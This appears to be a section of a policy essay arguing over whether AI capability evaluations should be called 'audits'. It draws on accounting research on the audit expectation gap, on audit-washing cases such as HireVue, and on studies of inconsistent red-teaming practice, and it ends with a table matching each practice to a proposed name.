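### What people expect from an audit

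Accountants have worried for about fifty years about the gap between what the public expects of an audit and what the auditor undertakes. ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019) traces the term "expectation gap" to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, general counsel of Arthur Young, the firm in the Osborne Computer case.

ACCA surveyed 11,000 people, 1,000 in each of 11 countries, and asked them to choose among four descriptions of an auditor's job. Only 34% picked the right one, that an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes. In the UK 25% did, which is no better than guessing. The question was rather fussy, because one wrong answer differed mainly in saying that the auditor "verifies" that there are no material mistakes. But 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job properly, which is a much bigger misunderstanding,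 since a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt because nobody wants its products.

People who understood what auditors do expected less of them. Of those who chose the right description of the job, 46% accepted that auditors can't always detect fraud, even when it materially affects the accounts, compared with 18% of those who thought auditors verify that accounts are accurate.

A better explanation would not necessarily close the gap. In the experiment reported in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, German auditors and users of accounts read either a bare audit opinion or one that also explained the auditor's responsibilities, and a gap remained. The ASC, a standards committee of American accounting academics, describes focus groups in which bankers, analysts and investors often misinterpreted "reasonable assurance" and "materiality". The non-professional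 investors said they didn't look for the auditor's report.

The two levels of assurance also cause problems. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed a fictional electronics company's statement about its water use to 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Some participants saw a report on an "examination", which gave reasonable assurance. Others saw a report on a "review", which gave limited assurance and included a warning that a review is substantially narrower than an examination. All participants then used 11-point scales to rate their confidence that the statement was fair, accurate and complete.

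The students rightly trusted the review less than the examination, but they trusted the review more than the auditors did. The two groups' trust in the examination did not differ significantly. Participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before continuing, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. People who hear only the name of the work would probably do worse. However, the difference between the groups over the review was only just statistically significant, and KPMG, which sells both kinds of assurance, helped fund the research.

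It isn't clear whether anyone has tested how readers interpret "audited" versus "evaluated" for an AI model. Bhaskar and colleagues changed both the name and the description of the work, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. Researchers could run a better test fairly easily by giving two groups the same summary of METR's results, calling the work an audit for one group and an evaluation for the other, and asking both how safe they think the model is. For now, the claim that "audit" misleads people about AI is a reasonable inference from accounting.

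### Comfort without knowledge

Even a reader who knows what auditors do may learn little from an audit. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can reassure people without informing them. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, whose work is much harder to measure. When an audit failed, people usually demanded more auditing. Power thought that auditors coped with hard-to-measure work by checking an organisation's systems of control instead, and that organisations responded by producing records for auditors to check. An auditor could confirm that every hospital ward had reviewed its complaints procedure without learning whether the nurses treated patients well.

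Power's argument is an interpretation of how institutions behave, and it is hard to test. It fits the EU's platform audits rather well, because most of the auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risk. It fits badly with capability evaluations such as METR's, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol directly. METR told readers not to trust the figures, so they gained some knowledge but very little comfort. Readers would have felt more comfortable if told that the model had passed an audit, though they would have had no better reason to.

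Some of NTIA's commenters feared "audit-washing", a deliberate or careless use of this effect. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, compares it to greenwashing. A company undergoes an inadequate audit, or audits itself, and takes credit for meeting standards that nobody has properly checked.

Their clearest AI example is HireVue, which sells hiring software. It advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but critics questioned the auditor's independence and the scope of the work. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

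The other examples are weaker evidence about AI, or about the word "audit". Google submitted a privacy assessment to the US Federal Trade Commission that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against some of its services during the same period. This is a good example of false comfort, but the more modest name "assessment" didn't prevent it. Meta's civil rights audit was not specifically about algorithms, and its auditors were scathing, writing in 2020 that the company's choices had left the American election exposed to interference. Goodman and Tréhu object mainly that nothing obliged Meta to act on the findings, and Meta's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

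These cases show that audit-washing can happen but not how common it is. New York's bias audits are better evidence, because Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor passing tools with hardly any demographic data.

### "Evaluation", "assessment" and "review"

"Evaluation" is an accurate word for measuring what a model can do, but readers can't tell from it who did the measuring or how well. Under the broad definition that Brundage and colleagues use, ten quick runs by the developer's own engineer and three months of work by an outside laboratory are both evaluations. Writers can add "internal" or "external" to show who did the work, but no short name can show whether the developer could block the results, so the evaluator has to disclose that in the report.

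"Assessment" is broader and can include judging somebody else's evidence. The German Marshall Fund paper treats it as weaker than an audit, because an assessor compares a company with its own goals, while an auditor applies external standards. Many people use the word more loosely, but it is fairly safe to use because it doesn't imply an assurance opinion.

"Review" might mislead an American accountant, to whom it means limited assurance. METR called its critiques of Anthropic's risk reports "reviews" without claiming to give limited assurance. Most readers will take the word in its everyday sense, as METR presumably did.

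### What red-teaming covers

The US military was using "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security experts adopted the term for thinking like an attacker, and AI developers then broadened its meaning further.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises and 104 research papers to find out what "red-teaming" meant in practice. The models, which include GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, are old now, but the range of practices is still striking. Some red teams were experts, some were online workers or people at a conference, and some were other language models. The online workers and conference-goers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, whereas two of the developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. People with little time tended to stick to the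 kinds of harmful output that were easy to produce, so more complicated dangers might have gone untested.

The papers varied just as much. Some researchers typed prompts by hand and others tampered with training data. In 69 of the 104 papers, researchers looked only for harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, so testers may judge the same answer differently. In 19, they looked only for harms that Feffer and colleagues thought everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information.

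Feffer and colleagues conclude that using red-teaming to answer every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, suggesting that companies cite red-teaming partly to show regulators and the public that they have the danger under control. Such motives are hard to prove. Red-teaming is also more useful than the criticism implies, because in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model.

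To make exercises easier to compare, Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for red teams to answer. Before starting, a team would state which version of the model it was attacking, which threats it was looking for and what would count as success. It would then record its resources and access, and say afterwards who could read its report. The list would help, but it is not a standard. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a narrower practice, in which testers imitate real attacks on a whole product instead of measuring the model alone. It still acknowledges many open questions about how to do the work. It isn't clear whether any later standard has settled what "red teaming" means.

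### Why a capability test is not red-teaming

Suppose a red team tries 200 prompts, and three of them get a model to explain how to make a toxin. The team has proved that the flaw exists, but it hasn't measured a failure rate of 1.5%, because it would naturally have tried similar prompts after the first success, and another team might have started with very different ones. If all 200 prompts had failed, the developer would have learned only that this team didn't find a prompt that worked.

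A structured capability test can't prove that a danger is absent either. But the evaluators fix the tasks and the scoring rule in advance, so a score of 14 out of 100 is the model's result on a known set of tasks, and another team following the same protocol should get a similar score. If a developer calls this test red-teaming, readers may think somebody also searched for dangers the tasks don't cover, and they may not realise that the score is repeatable.

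Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, who wrote that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may reduce how much people share about possible weaknesses. This is plausible, since an engineer has more reason to point out a weak spot to someone helping her fix it than to someone grading her. Calling a red-team exercise an audit could therefore affect what evidence it produces, as well as how readers understand it.

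### The case for keeping "audit"

People expect a lot from an audit, which is why campaigners like the word and accountants worry about it. Someone who hears that a model was audited is more likely to ask who the auditor was, who paid and where the report is than someone who hears that the company evaluated it. Audits also have a good record outside accounting. The AI Now Institute credits audits such as ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software used in criminal sentencing with a pivotal part in spurring campaigns against harmful AI.

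A stronger argument for letting AI evaluators use the word "audit" is that financial auditors had the name for decades before they had most of the duties. When English law first required financial audits in the mid-19th century, the German Marshall Fund paper explains, there was no organised profession, no uniform set of standards and no established training. American accountants began to organise themselves only around 1900, and independent audits became a regular part of the financial markets in the 1930s. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly says that auditors and others built trust in auditing over time, under economic, regulatory and political pressure. On this view, it is unfair to require AI evaluators to have everything in place before they may use the word.

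However, the duties may never follow the name. In the United States, financial auditors' duties came largely from federal laws passed after the crash of 1929, and nobody should want to wait for a comparable crisis in AI. A company that can already advertise an audit has little reason to pay for a stricter one. New York began calling its bias calculations audits in 2021 and still doesn't require auditors to give an opinion. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current approaches to AI auditing standards can be actively harmful. They think internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing" and that industry-led audits or standards lack credibility.

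Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require AI audits, and they want professional auditors to carry them out under established standards and government oversight. If a law did all of that, there would be little reason to object to the name "audit" for dangerous-capability evaluations.

Until then, the reply is more convincing than the case for keeping the word. Campaigners can demand independence and publication directly, for example by asking for an external evaluation that the developer cannot block. Reserving "audit" for work that carries an auditor's duties would also give evaluators who want the title a reason to accept those duties.

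### A name for each practice

Each name in the table applies to work that includes only what is described in the reason given for it. If an external evaluator also met the profession's requirements and signed an opinion, the name in the last row would fit their work.

| Practice | Most accurate name | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In-house capability test | Internal capability evaluation | The developer measures its own model, and "internal" warns readers that nobody independent was involved |
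| External capability test | External capability evaluation | An outsider measures the model but gives no opinion at a stated level of assurance |
| Red-team exercise | Red-team exercise, with the team, time and access stated | The team searches for flaws and doesn't measure how common they are; the details matter because the term covers so much |
| Local Law 144 calculation | Impact-ratio calculation | The auditor applies the city's formula and need not check that the data are complete or give an opinion, though "bias audit" remains the legal term |
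| Review of a developer's risk report | External assessment | Outside experts judge the developer's evidence and reasoning without agreed criteria, and "review" could suggest limited assurance |
| Compliance review of a safety framework | Compliance assessment | The reviewer compares the company's conduct with its own promises and doesn't judge whether the promises are good enough |
| Examination with a signed opinion | Assurance engagement, with the level stated | An independent practitioner tests the evidence against suitable criteria and takes responsibility for a conclusion; if any AI work is to use the word "audit", it should be this |
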